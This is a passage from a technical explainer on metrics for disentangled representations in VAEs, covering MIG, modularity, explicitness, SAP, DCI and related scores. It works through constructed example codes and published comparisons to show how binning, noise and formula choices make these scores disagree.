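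Case D needs a little more arithmetic. The sum v_1 + v_2 can come from one, two, three or four different pairs, depending on its value. A sum of 0 means that v_1 is certainly 0, whereas a sum of 3 leaves all four values of v_1 possible. The 16 pairs of factor values are equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty about v_1 is:

H(v_1 | z_1) = (2/16) × 0 + (4/16) × 1 + (6/16) × 1.585 + (4/16) × 2 = 1.34 bits

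The mutual information is therefore 2 − 1.34 = 0.66 bits. By symmetry, the difference v_1 − v_2 also shares 0.66 bits with v_1, and both dimensions share 0.66 bits with v_2. Averaging only the largest entry for each factor would give this code a score of 0.66/2 = 0.33, but subtracting the second-largest entry, which is equal to the largest, lowers the score to 0.

The factors in these examples are independent. When factors depend on each other, even a perfect code scores below 1. In the earlier fruit collection, colour carries 0.31 bits of information about type. Suppose one code dimension records the type and another the colour. The gap for type, which has an entropy of 1 bit, is (1 − 0.31)/1 = 0.69. The gap for colour, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits, is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. The MIG is about 0.65, and no code with separate dimensions for type and colour could score higher.

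### Two ways of estimating the information

The choice between sampled and mean codes also affects how researchers estimate the information. For the sampled code, Chen and colleagues use the whole data set and rely on the fact that mutual information is symmetric:

I(z_j; v_k) = H(z_j) − H(z_j | v_k)

The second term depends on how z_j is distributed among the pictures that share one value of the factor. On dSprites, 23,040 pictures share each horizontal position. The encoder gives each picture a bell curve for z_j, and the distribution for that position is the average of the 23,040 curves. Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 codes for each value of each factor to estimate the entropy, which took a few minutes on their data sets.

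The common alternative comes from disentanglement_lib, a library that Locatello and colleagues released with their study. It takes the mean codes of 10,000 pictures, divides each dimension into 20 bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each factor value. Locatello and colleagues chose the mean code because people normally use it after training.

Mean codes have to be binned in some way. If every picture has a slightly different mean, the exact value of a single dimension identifies the picture, and with it every factor. The mutual information between any dimension and any factor would then equal the factor's full entropy, so MIG would be zero for any model. In the sampled code, the encoder's noise prevents this.

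The number of bins can change the score considerably, as case C shows. Its first dimension takes the 16 values from 0 to 15. With 20 bins of equal width, each value gets its own bin and MIG is 1. With 8 bins, neighbouring values such as 0 and 1 share a bin, which leaves only 1 bit of information about v_2 and lowers MIG to 0.75. With 4 bins, each bin covers one value of v_1 and all four values of v_2, so the information about v_2 disappears and MIG falls to 0.5.

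Even 20 bins are too few for some factors. If a dimension perfectly tracks the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites, 12 of the bins hold two positions each and the other 8 hold one. The binned dimension then keeps only 4.25 of the 5 bits of information about position. Dividing by the full entropy would limit this factor's contribution to 0.85. Locatello and colleagues describe using 20 bins for the factor's entropy as well, which can offset the loss.

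Using many bins with few examples causes the opposite problem, because chance patterns look like information. A standard approximation puts this excess, in bits, at

(bins − 1)(factor values − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the number of examples. For a factor with four values, 20 bins and 10,000 examples, it is 0.004 bits, which hardly matters. Yeats, Liu and Li (2023), in *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, used these settings for dSprites but 50 bins for Beamsynthesis, a set of only 360 simulated signals from a particle accelerator. With 360 examples and 50 bins, a pure noise dimension would seem to share about 0.3 bits with a four-valued factor. In case A, that would lower MIG from 1 to about 0.85. Scores from the two data sets are therefore not directly comparable, even within the same paper. Chen and colleagues had presented freedom from such settings as one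 of MIG's advantages over earlier scores.

Binning also ignores scale if the bins run from each dimension's lowest value to its highest, as they did for Beamsynthesis. Suppose the encoder in case A gives z_3 a mean of 0.01 × v_1 and noise with a variance of 1. In the sampled code, z_3 shares less than 0.0001 bits with v_1, and MIG stays at 1. The mean code has no noise, and the four means fall into four different bins, so z_3 shares the full 2 bits with v_1. The gap for v_1 falls to 0, and MIG drops to 0.5. The passive dimensions described earlier could lower a VAE's score in this way.

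### When one dimension takes everything

Case C can also arise in training. *FAVAE* (Yamada, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced a VAE for sequences that treats a whole path as one input. One of its data sets, 2D Reaching, contains paths from a starting point to one of two goals. Each path curves inward or outward, with one of five degrees of curvature, so there are only 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 paths.

Yamada and colleagues found that a large β could push the information about all three factors into a single dimension, and that MIG then became large. A single dimension can hold this information because one number is enough to tell 20 paths apart. In the factor-code matrix they print as an example, all of the information is in the fourth dimension. They excluded such runs from their results.

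Yamada and colleagues describe this as a problem with simple data, where one dimension is enough for reconstruction. It should be less of a risk on dSprites, because a single noisy number would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of pictures. The problem can't be detected from the score alone, but they could recognise the affected runs from the matrix, where the same dimension has the highest mutual information with every factor.

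### When the code loses its information

A large β more often lowers MIG. Yeats and colleagues found that β-VAE reached high scores on dSprites only within a very narrow range of β, though scores there varied very little between runs. Kim and Mnih had already attributed poor disentanglement at high β to a loss of information. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) show in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* how that loss lowers MIG, whether or not the dimensions are separate.

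The gap can almost vanish even when the code never mixes the factors. Suppose the variables are normally distributed and each code dimension responds to only one factor, with squared correlation S. The mutual information between a dimension and its factor is −½ log₂(1 − S), which is 1.66 bits when S is 0.9, 0.5 bits when S is 0.5 and 0.007 bits when S is 0.01. Every other entry in the matrix is zero, so the gap shrinks as this value falls. A MIG near zero can therefore mean that the code mixes the factors, duplicates them or hardly encodes them at all.

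Vu and colleagues analysed a β-VAE simple enough to solve with equations. The factors are normally distributed, and the data are weighted sums of the factors plus noise. The encoder and decoder also compute weighted sums and add noise, with both the weights and the noise level learned in training. They proved that for any β above 1, repeatedly applying the conditions for an optimum drives the encoder's weights to zero. Each round brings in another factor of 1/β, so with β = 2, ten rounds multiply the weights by about 1/1,000. In the limit the code is pure noise, so its mutual information with every factor is zero, and so is the MIG.

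This happens because information costs more than it is worth. One nat of information about the data can improve the average reconstruction term by at most one nat if the decoder already describes the data as well as possible without the code. The same nat adds at least β nats to the penalty. In symbols, with H(x) for the entropy of the data:

objective ≤ −H(x) − (β − 1) I(x; z)

For β above 1, the right-hand side is largest when the code carries no information. The simplified model can reach this maximum because its decoder can ignore the code and learn noise with the same variances and covariances as the data.

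An image decoder usually can't do this. It predicts each pixel separately, so without a code it can only output an average picture. Suppose a 100-pixel picture is all white half the time and all black the other half. Without a code, the decoder has to give each pixel a probability of 0.5, and the reconstruction term is 100 × ln 0.5 = −69.3. One bit, or 0.69 nats, would raise it to 0, so encoding that bit could improve the objective up to a β of about 100. The theorem therefore explains how a heavy penalty can remove all information from the code, but its threshold of 1 doesn't apply to images.

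Vu and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with 5 factors, 100 observed variables and 10 code dimensions. They ran 50 trials at each setting, using both the equations and ordinary gradient-based training. They replaced MIG with I_m, which assigns the factors to code dimensions so as to maximise the total mutual information, because dividing by the entropy, as MIG does, is unreliable for continuous factors. A factor spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, has a continuous entropy of 0. I_m fell to about zero once β exceeded 1, and so did SAP, a score by Kumar and colleagues that measures a gap similar to MIG's, but in how well single dimensions predict a factor.

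### Adding a second reconstruction term

The remedy is the λβ-VAE, which Vu (2025), in *Disentanglement in Representation Learning*, had proposed together with I_m. It subtracts the squared reconstruction error, with a weight λ, from the β-VAE objective:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − λ E[‖x − x̂‖²]

Here x̂ is the reconstruction. In the simplified model, a decoder can offset a poor reconstruction in the first term by learning larger noise. Larger noise does not reduce the squared error, so a code that improves the reconstruction keeps some of its value.

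The equations also indicate how large λ has to be. Close to collapse, each round multiplies the encoder's response to a component of the data with variance s by (1 + 2λs)/β. With s = 1, β = 4 and λ = 0, the factor is 1/4 and the response shrinks toward zero. With λ = 2, the factor is 5/4, so the response grows and the code recovers. The extra term therefore raises the β at which the code collapses but doesn't rule out collapse at larger values. In the simulations, a positive λ preserved information about the factors even at β = 32.

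Vu and colleagues then trained convolutional VAEs with 15 code dimensions on dSprites, Shapes3D and the real photographs in MPI3D. They first trained ordinary β-VAEs for 150,000 steps, with eight values of β from 1 to 256 and ten random seeds. Once these had settled, they introduced the extra term and trained for another 50,000 steps with λ set to 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The runs with λ = 0 provide a comparison.

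For the ordinary β-VAE, MIG and SAP peaked at intermediate values of β on all three data sets and then declined. The decline was more gradual than in the simplified model and strongest on MPI3D. With a positive λ, reconstruction improved and both scores declined less at large β on all three data sets. The paper shows these results as curves and heat maps without listing the scores, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

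The experiment also doesn't establish that λ makes the dimensions line up with the factors. For one seed per data set, Vu and colleagues compare the factor-code matrix at β = 1 and λ = 0 with the one at β = 8 and λ = 32. The second matrix typically concentrates the information about each factor in fewer dimensions, but β changed as well as λ, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They note that preserving information doesn't solve the problem of identifying the true factors. The code in case D, for example, preserves all 4 bits but has a MIG of zero.

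## The modularity score and its companion, explicitness

The modularity score is computed down the columns of the table of four small codes, one code dimension at a time, whereas MIG is computed along the rows, one factor at a time. Modularity therefore penalises the merged dimension in case C, which receives the maximum MIG score.

Ridgeway and Mozer introduced the score to evaluate a training method that used labels. Their network received groups of examples that shared a value of some factor, such as hair colour, but not the identity of that factor. Training pushed each pair of groups apart on only two code dimensions and left the others unconstrained, which encouraged the network to give different factors different dimensions. The score can be computed for any code, whether or not it was learned with supervision, as long as the factor values of the test examples are known.

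### From the factor-code matrix to a score

Take one code dimension, z_j, and the K numbers that give its mutual information with each of the K factors. Call the largest of these θ_j. The modularity of the dimension is:

1 − [sum of the squares of the other K − 1 numbers] / [θ_j² (K − 1)]

A dimension scores 1 if it shares information with only one factor and 0 if it shares the same amount with every factor. The modularity score of the code is the unweighted average of its dimensions' scores. Ridgeway and Mozer estimate the mutual information by dividing each dimension into 20 bins of equal width.

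In case B, two dimensions copy v_1 and the third copies v_2. Each dimension shares 2 bits with one factor and 0 with the other, so the code scores 1, whereas its MIG was 0.5. In case C, the merged dimension shares 2 bits with each factor and scores 1 − 2²/2² = 0. In case D, the sum and the difference both share 0.66 bits with each factor, so both score 0.

A dimension that mixes two factors scores higher when there are more factors in total. If a dimension shares 2 bits with each of two factors and nothing with three others, it scores 1 − 4/(4 × 4) = 0.75, although it mixes the two factors equally. With seven factors it would score 0.83. *GDLAM* (2026), which applies the score to a model of robot movements, uses seven factors (six for the motion of the arm's end and one for the gripper), so even a value above 0.8 can come from dimensions that mix two factors equally.

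Factors with few values also have little effect on the score, because the formula uses mutual information in bits without dividing it by the factor's entropy. Suppose that shape and horizontal position in dSprites are the only factors, and that one dimension determines both. It shares 5 bits with position and 1.58 bits with shape, so it scores 1 − 1.58²/5² = 0.90. Dividing each number by the factor's entropy would make both values 1 and the score 0.

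### Why noise scores well

Cases A, C and D also contain dimensions of pure noise. Their true mutual information with both factors is zero, which makes the formula 0/0. Estimates from real samples are slightly above zero, so the formula returns a meaningless number. If the estimates for a noise dimension are 0.004 and 0.002 bits, for example, its modularity is 1 − 0.002²/0.004² = 0.75. Dividing by the largest estimate hides how small both estimates are, which is the only sign that the dimension is noise.

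If every noise dimension scores 0.75, the ideal code in case A gets (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. The score in case C rises from 0 to 0.5, since two of its three dimensions are noise, and the score in case D rises to 0.25. Spare dimensions thus lower a good code's score and raise a bad code's score.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. According to the approximation used earlier for MIG, the information that a noise dimension seems to share with a factor is proportional to the factor's number of values minus one. In dSprites this is 39 for rotation, 31 for each position, 5 for size and 2 for shape. The modularity of a noise dimension is therefore about

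1 − (31² + 31² + 5² + 2²) / (39² × 4) = 0.68

Using ten times as many examples divides all five estimates by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged. An encoder that output random numbers would score about 0.68 on dSprites, higher than the 0.5 that an encoder would score if each of its dimensions mixed three of the five factors equally.

Carbonneau and colleagues observed the fault in a controlled test with eight factors, in which they gradually replaced a perfect code with random numbers. They attribute the overly high scores to the division by the largest entry. In another test, they kept the code perfect but scored it on fewer and fewer of its eight factors. The modularity score worsened because a dimension that tracks an unmeasured factor looks like noise, and real data nearly always have unmeasured factors.

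### Explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer point out that the modularity score also doesn't show whether the code represents every factor. A code with three copies of v_1 and no trace of v_2 scores a perfect 1. They therefore report a second number, explicitness, which measures how well a simple classifier can recover the factors from the whole code.

To compute explicitness, they train a logistic regression for each value of each factor to separate the examples with that value from all the others. It computes a weighted sum of the code dimensions and turns it into a probability. They score it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random example with the value gets a higher output than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Explicitness is the average AUC over all values of all factors, so its floor is 0.5, and Carbonneau and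 colleagues rescale it to start from 0.

For the three copies of v_1, every classifier for v_2 has an AUC of 0.5, which shows that the representation is missing v_2. Explicitness also detects information that is present but hard to use. In case C, where z_1 = 4v_1 + v_2, z_1 is below 4 only when v_1 = 0, so a single threshold separates v_1 = 0 from the rest and the AUC is 1. But v_2 = 0 corresponds to z_1 = 0, 4, 8 or 12, and no single threshold separates these from the other values. The AUC for v_2 = 0 is only 0.63, although z_1 shares the full 2 bits with each factor.

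Explicitness can't replace modularity, however, because only the modularity score differs between cases A and D. Their explicitness is the same, since a weighted sum of the two mixed dimensions in case D recovers either factor.

The average can also hide the loss of a factor that has few values. For SmallNORB, Ridgeway and Mozer scored 54 values: 50 types of toy, two ranges of camera height and two ranges of direction. A code that identified every toy but contained nothing about height or direction would still reach (50 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/54 = 0.96. Listing the result for each factor would reveal the loss, and Carbonneau and colleagues recommend this for disentanglement scores in general.

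Ridgeway and Mozer tested the β-VAE on pictures of video-game characters, which vary in seven factors such as hair, armour and weapon. As β rose from 1 to 8, modularity improved and explicitness worsened, a trade-off that neither score would have shown alone. The drop in explicitness is consistent with a heavy penalty removing information from the code. Part of the rise in modularity might have the same cause, since the score can rise whether a dimension becomes purer or becomes empty. Their own method beat every version of the β-VAE on both scores, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because their method had labels.

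Both scores are still used. *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025), for example, uses them to argue that earlier methods may miss some of the relevant factors in radio signals.

### Should a code be compact?

Ridgeway and Mozer left compactness out of their definition partly because of angles, which they prefer to store as a sine and a cosine. Their explicitness score shows a further advantage of this arrangement. The sine and cosine place the angles on a circle, and a straight line can cut off any one point of a circle from the rest. A logistic regression can therefore single out every angle. If the code stores the angle as one number, the output of the regression can only rise or fall along the scale. For an angle near the middle, about half of the other angles get a higher output, and the AUC is close to 0.5. (A classifier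 that weighs all the angles against each other can avoid this, but Ridgeway and Mozer describe a separate one for each value.)

Ridgeway and Mozer also expect redundancy to ease training, because it makes many codes equally good. Carbonneau and colleagues add that many useful factors combine several simpler ones. A speaker's identity, for example, includes pitch, speech rate and other traits that even speech experts can't fully list. Measuring compactness would require separating and measuring all of these, but measuring modularity only requires checking that the dimensions for identity encode nothing else.

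Chen and colleagues, by contrast, consider duplicate dimensions unnecessary and built a penalty for them into MIG. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) take a one-to-one match as the ideal, in which the code is a reordered and rescaled list of the factors and any spare dimensions are inactive. Modularity alone can't measure the distance from this ideal, since it allows any number of dimensions to encode the same factor. Eastwood and Williams therefore score "completeness", their term for compactness, alongside disentanglement.

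Measuring completeness as well as disentanglement can reveal differences between models. Eastwood and Williams compared InfoGAN and a β-VAE on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle, using random forests to predict the factors. Disentanglement was nearly the same, at 0.91 for InfoGAN and 0.90 for the β-VAE, but completeness was 0.87 and 0.76. The β-VAE spread the horizontal viewing angle over more dimensions.

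But Eastwood and Williams concede that a single dimension with a standard bell curve as its target can't accurately represent an angle, which is a position on a circle. Some dimensions of their trained models resembled sines and cosines. The two sides therefore disagree less than their definitions suggest. Compactness is reasonable to want for a factor such as size, but not for an angle. A separate completeness score lets a reader make that distinction for each factor. MIG doesn't, because a low value could come from duplicated factors or from mixed ones. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored four angles as sines and cosines, the code got a modularity score of 1.0 and a MIG of 0.0.

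*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) points out that a code can't be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact when it has more active dimensions than the data have factors. If six dimensions are active and there are five factors, at least two dimensions must carry the same factor, or one must carry several. The paper prioritizes modularity. Its method, which restricts each dimension to a small set of learned values, scored higher than β-TCVAE on Shapes3D for modularity (0.95 versus 0.61) but lower for compactness (0.55 versus 0.62). These are the paper's own versions of the two scores.

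### Repairing the score

Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, proposed a companion for MIG that they call MIG-sup. It applies MIG's subtraction to a code dimension instead of a factor:

MIG-sup = (1/J) Σ_j [I(z_j; v_a)/H(v_a) − I(z_j; v_b)/H(v_b)]

Here v_a and v_b are the factors with the highest and second-highest mutual information with z_j, after division by entropy, and J is the number of "meaningful" dimensions. Li and colleagues intend the two scores to be used together. A low MIG indicates that several dimensions encode the same factor, and a low MIG-sup indicates that one dimension encodes several factors. Only a one-to-one code scores 1 on both.

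MIG-sup gives a noise dimension a score near zero instead of 0.75, because it subtracts the entries without dividing by the largest one. With estimates of 0.004 and 0.002 bits and an entropy of 2 bits, the dimension scores 0.001. Including it would still lower the score of case A to 0.67, so the average should cover only meaningful dimensions. Carbonneau and colleagues object that no objective threshold defines "meaningful" and that different thresholds can give the same code very different scores. They counted every dimension in their own tests.

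MIG-sup also penalises a dimension that carries too little information about its factor. A dimension that shares 0.5 of 2 bits with one factor and nothing with the others is perfectly modular, but contributes only 0.25. This partly explains why the sines and cosines in the test by Carbonneau and colleagues scored 0.7 on MIG-sup.

The alternative is to keep all dimensions and weight them by importance. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score weights each dimension by its share of the total importance for predicting the factors. The modularity score can do the same, using each dimension's total mutual information as its weight. In case A, the two useful dimensions have weights of 2 and the noise dimension has a weight of 0.006, so the noise hardly affects the average. The table compares these options for the four codes, assuming that every noise dimension has the estimates above.

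| Case | MIG | Modularity, plain average | Modularity, weighted | MIG-sup, all dimensions | MIG-sup, noise left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ideal | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B: one factor duplicated | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: both factors in one dimension | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D: sum and difference | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* instead drops dimensions whose range is less than a twentieth of the widest one. This should remove a VAE's passive dimensions, whose means barely vary, but not noise that varies as widely as the signal. The paper also divides each mutual information by the factor's entropy, and replaces the squares with the largest entry's share of the total, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A dimension split evenly between two of five factors then scores 0.375 instead of 0.75, provided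 it captures the same fraction of each one's entropy.

Software doesn't necessarily include such repairs. Latte, a library of disentanglement scores, has a threshold for ignoring empty dimensions, but its default of 10⁻¹² is far too low to exclude estimates of 0.004 bits. Binning also varies, with *GDLAM* using 20 bins with equal numbers of examples and Ridgeway and Mozer using bins of equal width. Such choices can change which model scores higher, as Locatello and colleagues found when they applied the modularity formula to matrices estimated in different ways.

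Weighting solves the problem of noise, but the weighted score can still be high when the code misses factors. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed an example with two factors and two dimensions. The first dimension has an importance of 1 for the first factor. The second has an importance of only 0.09 for the second factor and 0.01 for the first. The code barely captures the second factor, but the weighted disentanglement score is 0.957 because the weak dimension has little weight. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, removed nine of ten factors from an artificial code, and the weighted score remained perfect. Even a weighted modularity score therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of explicitness.

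## Why disentanglement scores disagree with each other

MIG and the modularity score are computed from the same table of mutual information but summarize it differently. Locatello and colleagues point out that several other scores also estimate a factor-code matrix and then reduce it to one number. Two scores can disagree because they estimate the matrix differently or because they reduce it differently.

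### SAP and DCI

Kumar and colleagues' SAP (separated attribute predictability) score fills the matrix by predicting each factor from one code dimension at a time. For a continuous factor, each entry is R², the share of the factor's variance that a straight-line fit explains. For a categorical factor, each entry is a classifier's accuracy. Much as MIG does, SAP then subtracts the second-largest entry for each factor from the largest and averages the differences.

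The framework of Eastwood and Williams goes by the name DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains one predictor per factor on the whole code and records how much the predictor relies on each dimension. The predictor can be a lasso regression, which computes a weighted sum and pushes unneeded weights to zero, or a collection of decision trees, such as a random forest. If R_jk is the importance of dimension z_j for predicting factor v_k, then p_jk = R_jk / Σ_k R_jk is the proportion of the dimension's importance that belongs to that factor. The disentanglement of the dimension is:

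D_j = 1 + Σ_k p_jk log_K p_jk

The sum is the negative entropy of the proportions. The logarithm has base K, the number of factors, so D_j runs from 0 to 1. With five factors, a dimension scores 1 if it matters for only one of them, 1 − log₅ 2 = 0.57 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. The code's score is the average of D_j, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, using each dimension's share of the importance for that factor. Informativeness is the prediction error.

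An example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues shows how much the second step matters. It has 11 factors and 11 dimensions, and each dimension has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. DCI disentanglement is 0.60, and the gap between the two largest entries is 0.78. The modularity formula gives 0.999 for the same numbers because it squares the entries, which makes the small ones negligible.

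Sepliarskaia and colleagues count the 0.60 as a failure of DCI, since every dimension clearly tracks one factor. The score is low because entropy rises sharply when importance is spread thinly over many factors. If the remaining 0.2 all went to one other factor, which is arguably worse, DCI would rise to 0.79.

### Scores that fix or change a factor

Three scores use no factor-code matrix, but they require control over the factors behind each picture. The BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced with the β-VAE, is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor was the same within each pair of pictures in a batch. Each batch has 64 pairs and one randomly chosen factor, such as size. The two pictures in a pair then have the same size but differ randomly in everything else. The classifier's input is the absolute difference between the two pictures' codes in each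 dimension, averaged over the batch. If a dimension tracks size, its average is close to zero.

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score holds one factor at a single value for a whole batch. It divides each dimension's variance in the batch by its variance over the data set and finds the dimension that varies least. Over many batches, a majority vote links each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. The score is the accuracy of these links in predicting the fixed factor.

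The interventional robustness score (IRS), by Suter and colleagues, measures the largest shift in a dimension when the factor it tracks stays constant and the other factors change. A smaller shift means the dimension is more robust.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores can be perfect for a thoroughly mixed code, because the classifier only needs a recognisable pattern. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed three dimensions from three normally distributed factors:

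z_1 = 0.5v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.5v_3
z_2 = 0.4v_1 + 0.5v_2 + 0.5v_3
z_3 = 0.4v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.6v_3

Fixing v_1 leaves z_1 with 62% of its usual variance, and z_2 and z_3 with about 76%. So z_1 varies least and identifies v_1, even though z_1 depends just as much on v_3. The other two factors are equally easy to identify, so the FactorVAE score is 1. In another example, each dimension copies one of two factors at random, and the BetaVAE score is 0.997.

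*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) compares several scores on constructed codes. A rotated code, in which every dimension mixes factors, scored 0.96 on BetaVAE, 0.40 on DCI disentanglement, 0.34 on FactorVAE and 0.17 on MIG.

### How far the scores agree on trained models

Locatello and colleagues ranked their trained models by each score and compared the rankings. Most scores correlated strongly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mildly on the other data sets. The modularity score was the clear exception, and IRS was a partial one. The closest pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement. IRS agreed poorly with BetaVAE and FactorVAE, although in theory whether a score fixes a factor or changes it should not matter when the factors are independent.

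Two scores can correlate strongly over thousands of models and still disagree widely about individual ones. Locatello and colleagues picked two models trained on Shapes3D, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, whose latent traversals look about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE had the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the DIP-VAE-I had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77). One possible reason is that DIP-VAE-I keeps all ten latent dimensions active, while Shapes3D has only six factors. Spare dimensions that duplicate a factor lower MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

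To test how the choice of score affects model selection, Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs on Cars3D and SmallNORB, using all 36 combinations of six β values and six code sizes on each dataset. The rankings by different scores often agreed only weakly, and some ran in opposite directions. Two people using different scores would have chosen different models, even if both scores were designed to measure the same property.

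Locatello and colleagues write in their conclusion that the scores "do measure the same notion of disentanglement", but a "not" seems to be missing. They found that the scores measure different notions, which often occur together in trained models but are not equivalent, and they repeat this finding a few paragraphs later in the conclusion.

### Exchanging the matrices

Locatello and colleagues combined every matrix with every formula to separate the effects of the two. They used three matrices: mutual information, importance in gradient-boosted trees (small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), and the accuracy of a linear classifier given one dimension at a time, as in SAP.

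When applied to the same matrix, the formulas of MIG, SAP and DCI completeness ranked the models very similarly. This is expected from their definitions, since all three measure whether one dimension holds most of the information about a factor. DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. In the original scores, however, MIG was closer to DCI disentanglement than to SAP. Much of the disagreement between MIG and SAP therefore comes from their matrices rather than from how they define disentanglement.

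SAP's matrix has many small non-zero entries, which Locatello and colleagues suspect come from chance correlations and difficulty fitting a separate threshold to each dimension. The other two matrices also differ from each other. For one of the best Shapes3D models, object colour and size were the most entangled factors when measured with trees, but orientation and wall colour were the most entangled when measured with mutual information.

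Changing the matrix while keeping the same formula generally changed the ranking of the models, by an amount that depended on the data set. The MIG and SAP formulas were less sensitive to this change than those of DCI disentanglement and modularity. Modularity's correlation with the other scores also varied greatly with the matrix, so it is the outlier partly because of how the matrix entries are estimated.

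Locatello and colleagues recommend applying DCI's second step to either the tree importances or the mutual information, and ideally to both. Using both matrices is a useful check because this formula is among the more sensitive ones. If the two scores rank two models differently, the difference between the models may be an artefact of the estimation.

### Tests on codes with a known structure

With trained models, nobody knows the correct score. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore skipped the training and constructed codes directly from factor values. For their noise test, they drew 20,000 examples of eight independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and mixed every factor with its own random noise:

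z_j = (1 − α)v_j + αn_j

In the experiment, α increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the results were averaged over 100 random seeds. Until α reaches 1, each dimension tracks exactly one factor, so a measure of modularity or compactness should ideally stay high while explicitness falls.

MIG and the other scores based on mutual information fell quickly under noise, because noise moves codes into neighbouring bins. When a dimension is equal parts factor and noise, it shares 0.72 bits with its factor. A factor divided into ten equal bins has an entropy of 3.32 bits, so MIG is at most 0.22, even though the code doesn't mix or duplicate factors. DCI was much more robust to noise. With a lasso, however, it gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness, because the lasso leaves a few arbitrary nonzero weights, which the formula counts as real relationships.

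For the mixing test, each dimension blended its own factor with a neighbour's:

z_j = (1 − α)v_j + αv_{j+1}

The last dimension used the first factor as its neighbour. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, modularity and compactness both worsened. The BetaVAE score stayed at 1 even at α = 0.5, because fixing a factor still made the differences smallest in a distinctive pair of dimensions. At α = 0.5, each dimension depends equally on two of the eight factors, and the gap in MIG is zero, as it would be if each dimension mixed all eight. DCI can distinguish these cases, because it gives 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 for an even split between two factors and 0 for an even split between all eight. The modularity formula gives 0.86 for the split between two.

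Another test used three eight-dimensional codes that were modular but not compact. One stored four angles as sines and cosines, one contained two copies of each of four factors, and one contained four copies of each of two factors.

| Score | Sines and cosines | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FactorVAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRS | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Modularity score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
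| DCI disentanglement, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI completeness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MIG is 0.0 whether the representation contains two copies of a latent or four, because it uses only the two largest mutual information values for each factor. DCI completeness differs between these cases when computed with a random forest. With a lasso, completeness is 1.0 regardless of the number of copies, because the regression selects one copy and drops the others.

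SAP's score of 0.6 for sines and cosines is an artifact of its linear fit. Over a full turn, a straight line fitted to the sine explains about 60% of the variance in the angle, while one fitted to the cosine explains almost none. This difference makes the cosine look useless, although it is as informative as the sine.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues show the same weakness with powers. If each dimension is the 15th power of its factor, the code determines both factors exactly, but SAP is only 0.32. SAP can also be too high. Suppose z_1 = v_1, z_3 = v_2 and an extra dimension holds v_1²⁵ + v_2²⁵. The extra dimension depends on both factors, but a straight line captures little of this. They report a SAP of 0.98, and exact R² values still give 0.90. Only MIG passed their analysis, but they judged it by whether each factor has one main dimension, which doesn't count the merged dimension in case C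 as an error.

Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with a random forest is the best all-round choice. It handles curved relationships, needs no bins and gives little weight to dimensions that carry no information about the measured factors. But it was by far the slowest score they tested, and a poorly tuned forest can overfit and make the code look less modular than it is.

### Information spread over several dimensions

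A factor-code matrix relates one dimension to one factor at a time, or at least assigns importance to each dimension separately. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz, 2024) describes two resulting errors.

One reason for disagreement is that a score can match several factors to the same dimension, as MIG does in case C, and so can fall when the code improves. Suppose pictures vary in colour and shape, with two equally likely values each. Dimension z_1 predicts each factor with 75% accuracy, and z_2 is noise. Each factor then shares 0.19 bits with z_1, and MIG is 0.19. If z_2 now learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy and remains independent of colour, the code is closer to having one dimension per factor. But z_2 now has the second-highest mutual information with shape, so the gap for shape shrinks to 0.07 and MIG falls to 0.13. Mahon and colleagues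 found a similar mismatch in a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D, where size and a colour factor both had their highest mutual information with the same dimension. They solve this by matching all factors at once, with a different dimension for each.

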